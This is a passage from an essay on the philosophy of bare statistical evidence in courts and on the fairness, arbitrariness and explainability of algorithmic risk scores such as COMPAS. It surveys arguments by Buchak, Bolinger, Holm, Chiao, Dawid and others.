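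### Belief and blame

Lara Buchak distinguishes between believing something and having a degree of confidence in it. You can be 99% confident that your lottery ticket lost without quite believing it. Buchak argues that blaming someone requires fully believing that they did wrong. On this view, the headcount justifies 99% confidence that Alex attacked the guard, but not the belief that he did, so nobody is in a position to blame him. If a criminal conviction expresses blame, a court should not convict him.

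The account suits criminal law, where a conviction condemns the defendant as well as imposing a penalty. But the blue bus case is a problem for it, as Moss argues, because a court can order a company to pay compensation without condemning anyone. Adams notes a second problem, which is that people sometimes refuse to rule against a defendant on statistics even when they think the evidence justifies believing that the defendant is responsible.

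### Who bears the mistakes

Under the threshold rule for decisions, if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction in the yard case is 10/11, or 91%. The headcount's 99% probability of guilt meets that threshold, but the witness's 85% does not. To reject the headcount, a court would have to treat a wrongful conviction as at least 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which would leave the witness even further below the threshold. No single threshold can therefore justify convicting on the witness but not on the headcount.

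Bolinger argues that group statistics and witness testimony put innocent people at different risks. If courts treat membership of a group as evidence of guilt, innocent members run a higher risk of conviction than other people do. The risk is worse if they can't leave the group and if courts use such evidence repeatedly. A witness's mistakes are more likely to harm whoever happens to resemble the attacker, and they don't usually endanger the same people over and over. The defendant's own choices also matter, so an innocent man who freely confesses has little ground to complain if the court believes him.

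Bolinger also thinks statistics are usually a less stable basis for a verdict. If the court learned that Alex was a pacifist and that only 5% of pacifists ever take part in assaults, it could no longer rely on the headcount. A court stops looking for such facts once it reaches a verdict, so it needs evidence that further inquiry is unlikely to overturn.

An advantage of this account is that it doesn't need a sharp line between statistics and other evidence. It explains why some people who would convict Alex on the headcount would object if the group were a race instead of the prisoners in a yard. It also implies that if witnesses wrongly identify black men especially often, black men have a complaint against relying on those witnesses, even though the witnesses' testimony is about a specific person.

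The best counterexample may be a case that Ross takes from Smith. During a riot, people carry 100 televisions out of a shop, and the shop's records show that only one was paid for. The police stop Joel, who has one of the televisions and says he bought it. The people who carried televisions out that day are not a lasting group, and nobody was forced to join them. A rule against convicting on the statistics would therefore protect no vulnerable group from repeated mistakes. But convicting Joel on a 99% probability of guilt seems wrong to many people. Bolinger could say that better evidence might turn up, but many would object even if the court were sure that it wouldn't.

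### Is the reluctance a mistake?

Some writers think courts should overcome their distrust, and *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction or a civil ruling. The main argument for this view is that courts make more mistakes when they refuse to use good evidence. In a hundred accidents like the one with the blue bus, a court would be wrong about 70 times if it always cleared the company and about 30 times if it always found the company liable. The extra 40 mistakes leave injured people without compensation from the company that hurt them.

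Psychology gives this view some support. In *Seeing is Believing*, Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014) report four experiments in which people remained reluctant to impose liability based on indirect evidence, even when the experiments controlled for factors that earlier theories had used to explain this reluctance. They call this an "anti-inference bias". If people distrust inferences in general, their distrust of market shares may not reflect any special insight into justice.

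The argument from mistakes is strong against anyone who wants courts to have knowledge for its own sake. It has less force against Bolinger, who cares about how mistakes are distributed as well as how many there are. The argument also takes the available evidence as fixed. If prosecutors could convict all hundred prisoners on a headcount, they would have much less reason to look for a clearer recording or persuade someone to testify. A rule that produced fewer mistakes with today's evidence could leave courts with worse evidence over time.

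### When justice needs statistics

Ross argues in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that people who worry about unfairness to defendants often forget the person who was harmed. He defends two sets of real decisions in which courts relied on statistics because no better evidence was available.

The first concerned British workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had negligently exposed them to it. According to a medical theory popular at the time, a single fibre could cause the disease, so one employer was responsible for each illness, but nobody could tell which. Under the usual rules, every worker would have lost. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) and later cases, British courts allowed workers to claim full compensation from any employer that had materially increased their risk. That employer could then recover money from the others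 in proportion to the risk each had created.

The second concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. It caused cancer in some of their daughters, who decades later could not find out which company had made their mothers' tablets. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a California court developed a rule that negligent manufacturers should pay according to their share of the market.

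These decisions also reverse the usual incentive argument. If asbestos victims could never win, employers would have less reason to protect their workers.

Ross extends the argument to the blue bus. Suppose Blue Bus runs 65% of the buses and Red Bus runs 35%, and they cause 100 untraceable accidents that cost the victims $10,000 each:

| Rule | Blue Bus pays | Red Bus pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
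| Dismiss every case | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hold the likelier company liable | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Divide each award by market share | $650,000 | $350,000 | $1,000,000 |

If each company causes accidents in proportion to its share, only the third rule makes both companies pay for roughly the harm they cause. It does this by making one company in every case pay for an accident it did not cause. The second rule gets 65 of the 100 cases exactly right, but it makes Blue Bus pay for all of Red Bus's accidents.

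The bus case differs from the real cases because only one bus driver had been negligent, whereas all the drug manufacturers and employers had been. Ross replies that companies with similar safety standards impose similar risks for each bus they run, and that a company with better standards could present evidence of them and pay less. He also thinks a company that could easily have installed trackers shares responsibility for the lack of evidence.

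I find nothing comparable in the prison yard.

A court can divide compensation between companies, but if it gave each of the hundred prisoners 99% of the usual sentence, it would certainly punish an innocent man. Ross limits his argument to civil law, where it is much more convincing.

### DNA matches from a database

Police sometimes find a suspect only by comparing DNA from a crime scene with a database, which lawyers call a "cold hit". Ross gives the example of a sexual assault in a secluded park. The victim can't describe the attacker, but the DNA matches a man on file for an unrelated reason. A forensic scientist puts the chance that the DNA is not his at one in ten million.

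Adams notes that courts increasingly hear cases based solely on DNA and that people generally accept them, so there is a serious objection to any theory that rules them out. Smith's theory does rule them out. Enoch and colleagues think theirs allows them, because if the defendant had not committed the crime, the police would probably not have found his DNA at the scene. Relying on DNA also doesn't weaken his incentive to obey the law, since he wouldn't expect a match if he stayed at home.

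But when one person in ten million shares a DNA profile, the chance that the DNA belongs to someone other than the man on file can be much higher than one in ten million. Suppose 30 million people could have committed the crime and no other evidence distinguishes them. About three innocent people would match by chance, in addition to the attacker. The man on file would then have about a 25% chance of being guilty, far less than Alex's 99%. If one person in a billion shared the profile, his chance of being guilty would be about 97%.

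The 25% match can still pass the sensitivity test. If the man is guilty, his DNA would almost certainly not have matched had he been innocent. Evidence can therefore be individualized in this sense and still leave guilt unlikely. Bolinger's account adds the concern that a database search can only find people already on file, so any false matches will fall on them. Before convicting on a cold hit alone, a court needs to know how many other people could have left the sample, and how the man came to be in the database.

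## Whether a risk score is evidence about the person

A bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 9 out of 10 because nine in ten past applicants with similar jobs, debts and credit records repaid. Like the headcount in the prison yard, the score measures how often something is true of a group. If a court may not convict Alex on a 99% headcount, it is unclear why a bank may refuse people loans, or a judge may jail them, on scores that are usually much less certain.

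### Holm's Merit Argument

The philosopher Sune Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, thinks the cases are alike. His Merit Argument has four premises:

1. When an institution hands out a benefit, some property makes a person merit it. A bank, for example, should lend to people who will repay.
2. The institution must be justified in believing that a person has this property when it decides about them.
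3. Bare statistical evidence does not justify that belief.
4. An institution that has only an algorithm's score has only bare statistical evidence.

Holm concludes that institutions should not allocate benefits on such scores alone.

He supports the first premise with an example. A bank lends to applicants with full-time jobs and keeps a list of them on a computer. The computer breaks, so the bank instead uses a model that predicts employment with 95% accuracy. The applicants haven't changed, so someone with a full-time job still merits a loan, even if the model gives her a low score.

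The requirement of justified belief extends Lara Buchak's account of blame. On her account, we first settle whether someone committed a theft, and then blame her based on how bad the theft was, not on how likely it is that she did it. Holm thinks granting or refusing a benefit works the same way, and a bank relying on odds has skipped the first step and is only betting on the applicant. He cites several theories to support the claim that odds don't justify belief, including sensitivity and normic support, but doesn't choose between them.

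The requirement of justified belief is the easiest premise to doubt. A jury that convicts declares that the defendant did it, but a bank can refuse a loan without believing that the applicant will default. It may be unwilling to take a 30% risk, or willing to take it only at a higher interest rate. Repayment also lies in the future, whereas Holm's story is about whether the applicant has a job today.

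### A child and an eye scan

In another of Holm's cases, a county gets more reports of child mistreatment than it can investigate. An algorithm uses public records to score each report, and a case worker visits only if the algorithm predicts mistreatment. Hannah scores 3 out of 10, so nobody visits. Holm objects that the county has in effect found Hannah safe on the same kind of evidence as the headcount.

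Something has clearly gone wrong, but the threshold explains it at least as well. Holm assumes the institution sets the threshold to maximise accuracy, which here means ignoring every child whose risk is below 50%. If missing a mistreated child is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold should be 1/11, or about 9%, and someone should visit Hannah. Staying away would be just as wrong if a neighbour's testimony left a 30% chance of mistreatment.

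In Holm's third case, a country short of eye doctors uses software to check photographs of diabetic patients' retinas for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The software is as accurate as human experts. Harry scores 2 out of 10, so the clinic tells him to come back in a year instead of sending him to a specialist.

Holm counts this score as bare statistics too, which seems wrong. Retinopathy damages the retina, and the damage shows in the photograph. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls evidence "diagnostic" if the outcome causes it, and "predictive" if it points towards the outcome without being an effect of it. Harry's photograph is diagnostic and therefore closer to a witness's report than to a headcount, because it would probably have looked different if his eyes had been in a different condition. The software reports its result as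 a frequency, but we could describe an eye doctor's judgments the same way, by counting how often she has been right.

An obvious objection to Holm is that the more accurate method gets more help to the people who need it. Enoch and colleagues pose a choice between two legal systems, and in a similar choice here, most parents would want whichever system finds more mistreated children. Holm replies that a decision's legitimacy also depends on how the institution reached it. Because the decision expresses a judgment about what someone merits, it needs evidence that can justify that judgment.

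But Holm finds it hard to accept that his Merit Argument would forbid the eye screening. He therefore treats it as one reason against relying on bare statistics, and says other reasons can outweigh it. On this view, a health agency may use the software if it openly explains why the gain in efficiency is worth it. So the argument no longer rules out any system by itself. Holm also gives no way to work out how many extra cases of blindness a better kind of evidence would justify, and the patients would probably not accept any.

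### Chiao's defence of accuracy

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao starts from the claim, which Holm could accept, that we always have a reason to want accurate verdicts, even if other values sometimes outweigh it. He does not think a general objection to algorithms in court can rest on the intuition that evidence about people who resemble you, however many there are, is much weaker than evidence about you.

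Chiao compares two bail hearings. In one, the judge follows a tool that weighs the defendant's age, sex and charge. In the other, the judge considers those facts and also the defendant's manner in court, criminal record, lack of steady work and drug problems. The second judge is generalising too, because lack of steady work is relevant only if people without it are more likely to abscond or offend. Even Professor X's broken leg matters only because people in hip casts rarely go to the cinema. The main difference between the hearings is that someone has tested the tool's generalisations against data.

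He also points out that bail decisions are about risk. The prosecution has to show that the defendant is at elevated risk of fleeing or committing a crime, whereas at a trial it has to prove that the defendant did something, and a probability expresses the court's uncertainty about whether they did. A judge at a bail hearing can accept a well-calibrated score as evidence of that risk without believing that the defendant will flee.

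This is a strong reply to Holm because it suggests that the property that matters at a bail hearing is the risk itself. People who think nobody should lose their liberty over a risk will still object to the detention, but their objection is to bail law, and it would apply equally if a judge had estimated the risk unaided.

Chiao has to defend using statistics to prove past acts at trial. He prefers to judge a method of proof by how well it separates guilty from innocent people across many cases, rather than by what the evidence in one case would have shown if the defendant had been innocent. He also denies that an innocent man who spends years in prison is wronged less if the court relied on a mistaken witness than if it relied on good statistics.

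Another argument against using statistics appeals to the rule of law. Courts are supposed to check that the government may use its power against this person, and relying on evidence that it could usually do so against similar people seems to skip that check. Chiao replies that courts must also treat like cases alike, which requires them to decide which similarities count. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a trial court used the average amount of heroin that Nigerian couriers carried through the same airport to estimate how much one courier had smuggled. An appeals court rejected the estimate because the statistics were about drug trafficking in general. But any sentencing decision compares the offender with others in some respects and ignores the rest, such as Shonubi's day job collecting tolls.

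Insisting on individualized evidence can also hurt defendants. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man on death row in Georgia presented statistics showing that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed Black victims. The US Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4, holding that the statistics, even if sound, did not show that anyone had discriminated in his case.

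Chiao concludes only that, if accuracy always counts, a court needs a good reason to reject a more accurate tool, though it may have one. Holm's weakened conclusion is compatible with this. Chiao and Holm disagree about whether the kind of evidence matters at all once accuracy, cost and the law's effects on behaviour have been considered.

### Recidivism scores and DNA software

*Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) objects to some software but accepts others. It adopts Martin Smith's idea of normic support, which evidence provides only if a mistake would need a special explanation. One of its examples is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison partly because of his COMPAS score.

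If a man with a high risk score never reoffends, that needs no special explanation, because some people with the same features don't reoffend. But suppose his mother testifies that he has been getting worse for years, taking harder drugs and getting into more trouble with the police. If he then stops offending, we would look for a reason, perhaps a new relationship or a religious conversion. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that a severe sentence can be based on a prediction from testimony like hers, but not on a COMPAS score alone.

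They acknowledge that individualized predictions may be unreliable, and this is a serious problem for their view. If half of the mothers who made such predictions were wrong, their sons would have little reason to prefer those predictions to a score that is wrong a third of the time. The mother is also generalizing, since her evidence is worrying only if downward spirals usually continue.

Schmidt and colleagues have a better argument, which is that a prisoner who expects a high score whatever he does has less reason to change. This applies to scores based on fixed facts, such as age at first arrest, but much less to scores that fall when a prisoner finishes drug treatment.

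Their example of acceptable software comes from the case of Martell Chubbs. In 2012 police arrested him for a 1977 murder in California after his profile in a database matched DNA from the scene. One company estimated that 1 in 10,000 unrelated Black people would match. TrueAllele, a commercial program, later calculated that a match was 1.62 quintillion times as likely if Chubbs had left the DNA as if an unrelated Black person had. A court convicted him in 2016.

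Assuming that TrueAllele was right and that any of about 800,000 Black men in California could have left the DNA, Schmidt and colleagues put the probability that it was Chubbs's above 99.9999999999%. They also argue, against Smith himself, that the match provides normic support, because a single chain of events explains the match if Chubbs left the DNA, while the alternative explanation requires a different culprit and an enormous coincidence.

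However, the probability of a coincidental match seems to matter most. If the figure of 1 in 10,000 were right, about 80 other men in the same population would match by chance, and Chubbs would have roughly a 1% chance of being the source. A single chain of events could still explain his match, but no court should convict him on it. Schmidt and colleagues could reply that coincidence is a good explanation when 80 coincidental matches are expected, but then whether evidence is individualized would depend on the probabilities.

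The direction of cause and effect is a clearer reason to treat the two kinds of software differently. A murderer can leave DNA at the scene, but a future crime can't affect today's score, so no forecast can be diagnostic of the event it predicts, whether it comes from COMPAS, a judge or a mother. A legal system that demanded diagnostic evidence for everything would have to stop using predictions in bail and parole decisions.

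### Jorgensen on being treated as an individual

In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen, who has also published as Bolinger, offers an objection that does not rely on a theory of knowledge. Her account of the prison yard was about which innocent people bear the risk of a court's mistakes. In this paper, she asks what it means to have a right "to be treated as an individual".

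Jorgensen reads the right as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. On this reading, crimes by some members of a group do not weaken the other members' claim to be left alone. She does not think the right is about using more personal detail, since COMPAS already uses many details about a defendant and its predictions still depend on how other people behaved.

She therefore sets three conditions on any predictor used in criminal law. People must be able to control whether it applies to them. They must know that the authorities use it, so that they can avoid it or campaign against it. If it imposes unavoidable extra burdens on some people, they must also receive benefits that outweigh those burdens.

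The requirement that predictors be within a person's control rules out age, sex and race, as well as things that people can change only in theory, such as growing up in an unstable family or living in a high-crime area. Jorgensen also excludes income, education and previous contact with the police, because using them adds to the burdens of people whom society has already treated unfairly. These exclusions would leave little of COMPAS or the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and she doubts that the remaining predictors would be accurate enough to justify using them for street crime. She is more hopeful about fraud and wage theft, because each offence has more victims and the suspects are mostly well-off people for whom extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance.

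Jorgensen argues that police need to worry about criminals avoiding a known predictor only if it has a weak connection to the crime. If police watch for people buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which can be used in bombs, anyone who stops buying it to avoid attention also finds it harder to build a bomb.

Jorgensen's conditions would make predictions less accurate. The two-input formula that matched COMPAS used age and previous convictions, and a court that dropped age would probably have to accept more needless detentions or more crime. She thinks a general gain in efficiency cannot justify placing the burdens on particular people.

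That seems right when a score adds a burden, such as a longer sentence for being young. It is less convincing when a tool replaces judges who already hold youth against defendants, and less consistently than the tool does. A young defendant may be less likely to go to jail with the tool than without it. Jorgensen accepts that whether to adopt a tool depends partly on the alternative. But she warns that a reform that spares most people can make it harder for the rest to win further changes, because they have less political power.

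### Predictors that depend on injustice

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two imaginary systems for sending out police patrols. One forecasts crime from historical records, and the other responds to crimes captured by cameras spread evenly across the city. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents suffer most of the harm from mistakes. Yet the forecasting system seems less fair, even if the two have equal error rates.

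They explain the difference with a counterfactual test. They imagine a similar world without the injustices involved in the mechanism that makes a piece of evidence informative, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative there. Camera footage would still show where crimes happen. A neighbourhood's past crime rate might no longer predict much, because in many places the connection depends on segregation, underfunded schools and concentrated poverty. Past thefts at a busy railway station would pass the test, since crowds would attract pickpockets in a just society too.

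When evidence fails the test, there is reason for caution about using it punitively, but a stronger case for using it to support people. A city could use the same crime records to decide where to put better street lighting. Loi and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. Patients without stable housing may do worse on a scarce drug because they miss appointments or have nowhere to store it. A hospital that predicts this should offer them transport or storage instead of refusing the drug. However, the hospital may consider type 2 diabetes if it makes the drug less effective, because it would also do so in a just society. This holds even though injustice has made diabetes more common among poor patients.

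Loi and colleagues think that COMPAS and the PSA rely on patterns that would probably disappear in a just society, and they mention prior arrests, addresses and employment. The PSA uses only age and criminal history, so whether its patterns would disappear depends on why past offences predict later ones. Part of the connection probably comes from poverty and uneven policing, and part from habits that would exist in any society. The test allows only a pass or a fail, but criminal history most plausibly passes in part, and nobody knows how large that part is.

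Young people would presumably commit more crimes than old people even in a just society, so age seems to pass the counterfactual test. But it fails Jorgensen's conditions, because nobody can control their age. Credible threats that the defendant made during the crime satisfy both.

A predictor that would be useless in a just world can still be a sign of real danger in this one, and many of the likely victims live in the same neighbourhoods as the people it flags. Loi and colleagues can accept this because they ask only for more caution, not a ban. Their test is most useful when an institution could use the same prediction either to punish people or to help them.

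### Does a person have one true risk?

The reference class problem, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described in 1949, casts doubt on whether a defendant has a real risk apart from the groups he is placed in. He belongs to many groups, each with its own rate, just as Meehl belonged to many groups with different rates of dying within the year. If a defendant with a score of 30% objects that his real risk is much lower, he is assuming that such a risk exists.

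*On Individual Risk*, by the statistician Philip Dawid (2014), gives the example of Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose he has failed 10% of his other exams, and 40% of other students fail statistics. Both figures are reasonable estimates of his risk of failing, but the first leaves out how difficult the statistics exam is, and the second leaves out Karl's ability. Combining them requires a model of how ability and difficulty interact, and there may be more than one such model.

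Dawid calls the value that a person's risk score would settle on as we learned more about them the "deep" risk, and sees little evidence that it exists. Each new fact about a man called Sam reduces the number of people who match him, until only Sam is left. Even a coin toss might have a probability of 0 or 1 for someone who knew the position and speed of every molecule involved.

Dawid also tries working in the other direction, from forecasts about individuals to frequencies in groups. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall but badly wrong on the odd-numbered days taken alone. Dawid therefore requires forecasts to be calibrated on every subset of cases that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. He shows that if two forecasters with the same information both meet this requirement, their forecasts must converge as the number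 of cases grows.

This result comes close to giving each person a correct risk, but it holds only in the long run, so one could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still meet the requirement. No method can guarantee forecasts that meet it. The correct forecasts would also be different for a forecaster with more information.

Dawid concludes that objective individual risk does not exist. To assess a prisoner called Cain for parole, he would consider everything he knew and state the odds at which he would bet on Cain committing a violent act. Other people could decide whether to trust him by checking his earlier forecasts. He adds that forecasts based on a few simple facts are easier to check, so a statute might specify which facts to use. A prisoner could then appeal by arguing that the forecast left out something relevant about him.

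*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities with models instead of discovering them in the world. That may resolve the philosophical puzzle, but a court still has to choose a model and defend the choice to the people it affects.

If Dawid is right, a risk score is evidence about the person in a limited sense. When a defendant's score is 30%, the court can say that about 30% of people with the same recorded facts go on to offend, and that it knows nothing else about him that should change the figure. It can't call 30% his risk without that qualification, although he also can't complain that the figure differs from his true risk. Chiao's claim that bail is about risk needs the same qualification, because "elevated risk" has to mean elevated given what the court knows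 or could reasonably have found out.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

A person's score can depend on which model the developer happened to choose, even when the recorded facts stay the same. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases in which similarly accurate models make conflicting predictions.

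In the paper's simplest example, 100 people fall into four groups of 25. Four models tie for the highest accuracy, 75%, and each is wrong about a different group. Any two models therefore disagree about 50 people, and whichever model is used, all 100 people would get a different prediction from at least one of the others.

Marx and colleagues looked for conflicting predictions between models, using the data on Florida defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS. They found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but made a different prediction for more than 17% of defendants. Across all the models within that margin, the choice of model could change the prediction for 44% of defendants.

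High accuracy limits how often two yes-or-no models can disagree, because whenever they disagree about someone, one of them is wrong. Marx and colleagues prove that if the best model has an error rate of R and the other model's is at most ε higher, they can disagree about at most 2R + ε of the cases. If R is 35%, about the same as COMPAS's error rate, and ε is 1%, the maximum is 71%. If R is 5%, the maximum falls to 11%. This supports the argument from accuracy, but tools for predicting crime are far less than 95% accurate.

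*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that near-optimal models can give the same person substantially different risk estimates, so reporting a probability instead of a label does not avoid disagreement between models. The paper recommends that developers measure and report the range of estimates.

A prediction can also depend on which past cases happened to be in the training sample. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) measures this with "self-consistency", which is how often two models trained in the same way on different samples agree about a person. If 100 such models all call a man low risk, his self-consistency is 100%. If they split 90 to 10, two models picked at random agree about 82% of the time. If they split evenly, two models agree only about half the time, and his label is effectively a coin toss. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*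 (2024), a longer work that includes this research, reports that predictions in some cases are so unstable that the decisions are effectively arbitrary. It describes a method that combines many models and gives no prediction when they disagree too much.

The problem may be smaller in practice than the results of Marx and colleagues suggest, because they searched for the models that disagreed most. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons have used for more than 15 years and built many similarly accurate alternatives to it. These models agreed with each other substantially more often than the theoretical minimum. Where they still disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns.

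It is also unclear how bad arbitrariness is. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by a single employer does not usually wrong the person it excludes. They worry more about many employers using the same system, because its quirks could then shut the same person out of a whole line of work. They suggest adding randomness so that different employers reject different people.

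That remedy suits jobs better than jail, since a defendant has only one hearing and cannot apply to another court. But courts that use no model are also arbitrary in this way. In New York City, defendants came before strict or lenient judges by chance. A defendant whose prediction depends on the choice of model has a fair complaint, but it counts against the model only if judges would have treated people like him more consistently.

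### Reconciling the models

When two models disagree about a lot of people, the disagreement can be used to improve them. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), by Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and a co-author, gives a procedure for doing this. With some made-up numbers, it works like this:

1. Find the defendants to whom model A gives a much higher risk than model B. Suppose A's scores for them average 50% and B's average 20%.
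2. Check what happened to a sample of similar defendants. Suppose 40% were rearrested.
3. Correct the model that is further off, by raising B's scores for this group by 20 percentage points.
4. Look for another large group on which the models still disagree, and repeat.

At least one model must be wrong about the group's average, because the rearrest rate can't be both 50% and 20%. Correcting a model's average for a group always reduces its squared error, here by an average of 0.2², or 0.04, per person in the group. The process needs a modest amount of data, and it must end because squared error can't fall below zero. When it ends, the two models rarely disagree by much.

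This considerably weakens the claim that accurate models can give anyone any risk score. People working in good faith with the same kind of data have no excuse for leaving large disagreements unresolved. The procedure does not find anyone's true risk, as the paper acknowledges, and it still leaves small disagreements, which can change a decision. If a court detains everyone above 30%, scores of 29% and 31% lead to opposite outcomes.

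The procedure also needs outcomes, which courts have only for the people they release. If two models give different scores to a kind of defendant whom judges nearly always jail, there may be no data to show which model to correct. Singh and Castillo's rule of using the lowest score has the advantage of giving these defendants, and those close to the threshold, the benefit of the doubt. The rule will also release some people who go on to offend, so a court that adopts it is judging how much each kind of error matters, which it cannot determine by comparing the models' accuracy.

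## Reasons, explanations and the chance to contest

Suppose a court jails a man because a model rated him a high flight risk, and he would in fact have fled. The decision was correct, but if nobody can tell him why he was rated that way, he may still think the court has wronged him. Some philosophers agree, and procedural law partly supports him, although courts also treat accuracy as a reason to offer people less procedure.

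### Duties to the person

David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue that people who make high-stakes decisions about others owe them "duties of consideration". On their account, decision-makers must decide on relevant grounds (a practical duty) and reason properly from the evidence (an epistemic one). A loan officer who refuses everyone born in July may correctly reject an applicant who would have defaulted, but he hasn't given her application any real consideration. A bank that uses an opaque model may not know whether its own refusals rest on similarly irrelevant grounds.

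The bank can answer that its model, unlike birth months, predicts repayment. The model's accuracy is some evidence that it relies on something relevant, but the bank still doesn't know what. Perhaps the applicant scored badly because she has an old phone, which is correlated with default in the bank's records. She may have kept it because she is careful with money, but the bank can't take that explanation into account if it doesn't know that the phone mattered.

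In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that everyone has an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to look after their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. Someone who has lost a housing benefit, for example, can use an explanation to prove that the agency recorded the wrong income, or to calculate how many hours they can work next year without losing the benefit again. Vredenburgh thinks people need to know both the rules that produced a decision and the supposed justification for those rules, since a claimant may want to argue that the income limit itself is unfair.

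An accuracy figure is a poor substitute for explaining a decision and giving people the chance to contest it. If an agency decides 100,000 claims with 99% accuracy, it makes 1,000 mistakes, and the figure doesn't identify them. Claimants often know facts that would reveal the mistakes, but they can't tell which facts matter unless someone explains the decision.

The philosopher Christine Susienka would not consider an explanation enough. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, she argues that people facing a life sentence, or losing insurance cover for a life-saving treatment, deserve a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for their particular life. She thinks that handing such decisions to AI denies people a basic form of respect, even if human experts would have decided the same way. She therefore supports a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, and wants the public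 to debate which ones.

Susienka's view fits judges and doctors best, because they already have duties to the people they judge or treat. But a patient whom a tired doctor wrongly turns away may die, despite having received a human decision. Many patients would give up the respect that a human decision shows them for a better chance of treatment. They might get both if their doctor used an accurate model, had the time and authority to disagree with it, and took responsibility for the result.

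### Justifiability instead of explanation

The usual tools for explaining opaque models have serious limits. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) discusses LIME, a program that builds a simple model to imitate the complex one near a single case. If a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, LIME might produce a formula in which his income counts heavily, and the bank could then tell him that a higher income would have changed the result. The same formula may be wrong for another applicant, Stacey, because the complex model's boundary between approval and refusal is a curve, and a straight line can match a curve closely at one point but not everywhere.

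Another tool, SHAP, is based on a method for dividing the results of teamwork. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a taxi ride that costs Alice and Bob $20 in total. If Alice calls the taxi, her share is $10 and Bob's joining adds $10. If Bob calls it, his share is $15 and Alice's joining adds $5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice $7.50 and Bob $12.50. SHAP similarly divides a prediction among the facts used to make it. This is one reasonable way to divide the credit, but it does not describe how the model worked.

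Babic and colleagues argue that these tools are presented as giving motivating reasons but at best give normative ones. A motivating reason is what actually moved someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act, regardless of who did it or why. They propose that institutions stop pretending to offer motivating reasons and openly offer normative ones. On their account, a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms. They think people can trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable without understanding it, much as patients trust paracetamol. This argument draws on London's point about unexplained medicines.

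When a model allocates donated organs, for example, patients want to know whether the pattern of allocation is fair, and they could not learn this from a description of the model's internal calculations. Transparency can even reduce trust for good reason. If a simple, fully explained formula lowered the chances of getting an organ for anyone who drove a red sports car, patients who understood it would trust it less.

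This is convincing as a defence of the choice of policy, but less convincing for the individual patient, who may accept that the system is fair overall and still suspect that someone entered his blood type wrongly. Babic and colleagues compare a justifiable model to a trial judge whose ruling goes to appeal. The appeals court examines whether the judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons, not what the judge's true motives were. But the comparison also weakens their argument, because the trial judge has given reasons about this case that the losing side can attack. A general defence of the allocation policy doesn't give the patient reasons about his own case that he could contest.

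### People also invent their reasons

Defenders of opaque models reply that human explanations are often no better. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. A judge who explains a sentence may know no better than the shoppers what led to the decision.

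This reply is damaging if explanations matter because they reveal a decision-maker's real motives, but a stated reason can be useful even if it is invented. When a judge writes that she is detaining a man because he missed two hearings, his lawyer can check the court records and show that he attended both. If she releases another man with two missed hearings the next day, a lawyer can ask what the difference was. The judge has to defend her stated reason even if she invented it. An institution could give reasons of this kind alongside a model's score, but they would be useful only if it were willing to change the decision when the reasons turned out to be false.

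The other reply is that using a less accurate model also wrongs people. Suppose an opaque model wrongly rejects 300 of 10,000 benefit claims, and a model that people can understand wrongly rejects 500. An agency that chooses the second so that it can explain its decisions denies 200 more people money they need. Those people could reasonably say they would rather have had the money than an explanation.

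The comparison changes if people can appeal. If good explanations help half of the 500 people wrongly rejected by the understandable model get their rejections overturned, 250 mistakes remain. If only a tenth of the 300 wrongly rejected by the opaque model succeed without an explanation, 270 remain, slightly more than with the understandable model. But if only a quarter of the 500 succeed, 375 mistakes remain and the opaque model is clearly better. People who are ill or overworked often don't appeal at all, so an agency can't assume that explanations will make up for a less accurate model. It has to count the mistakes that remain after appeals, which an accuracy test of the model alone doesn't measure.

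Using a method people can understand sometimes requires no loss of accuracy. The readable pneumonia model was about as accurate as the opaque ones, and a formula with two inputs matched the accuracy of COMPAS. An institution that justifies a secret or opaque method by its accuracy should at least have tested a simpler one.

### What due process measures

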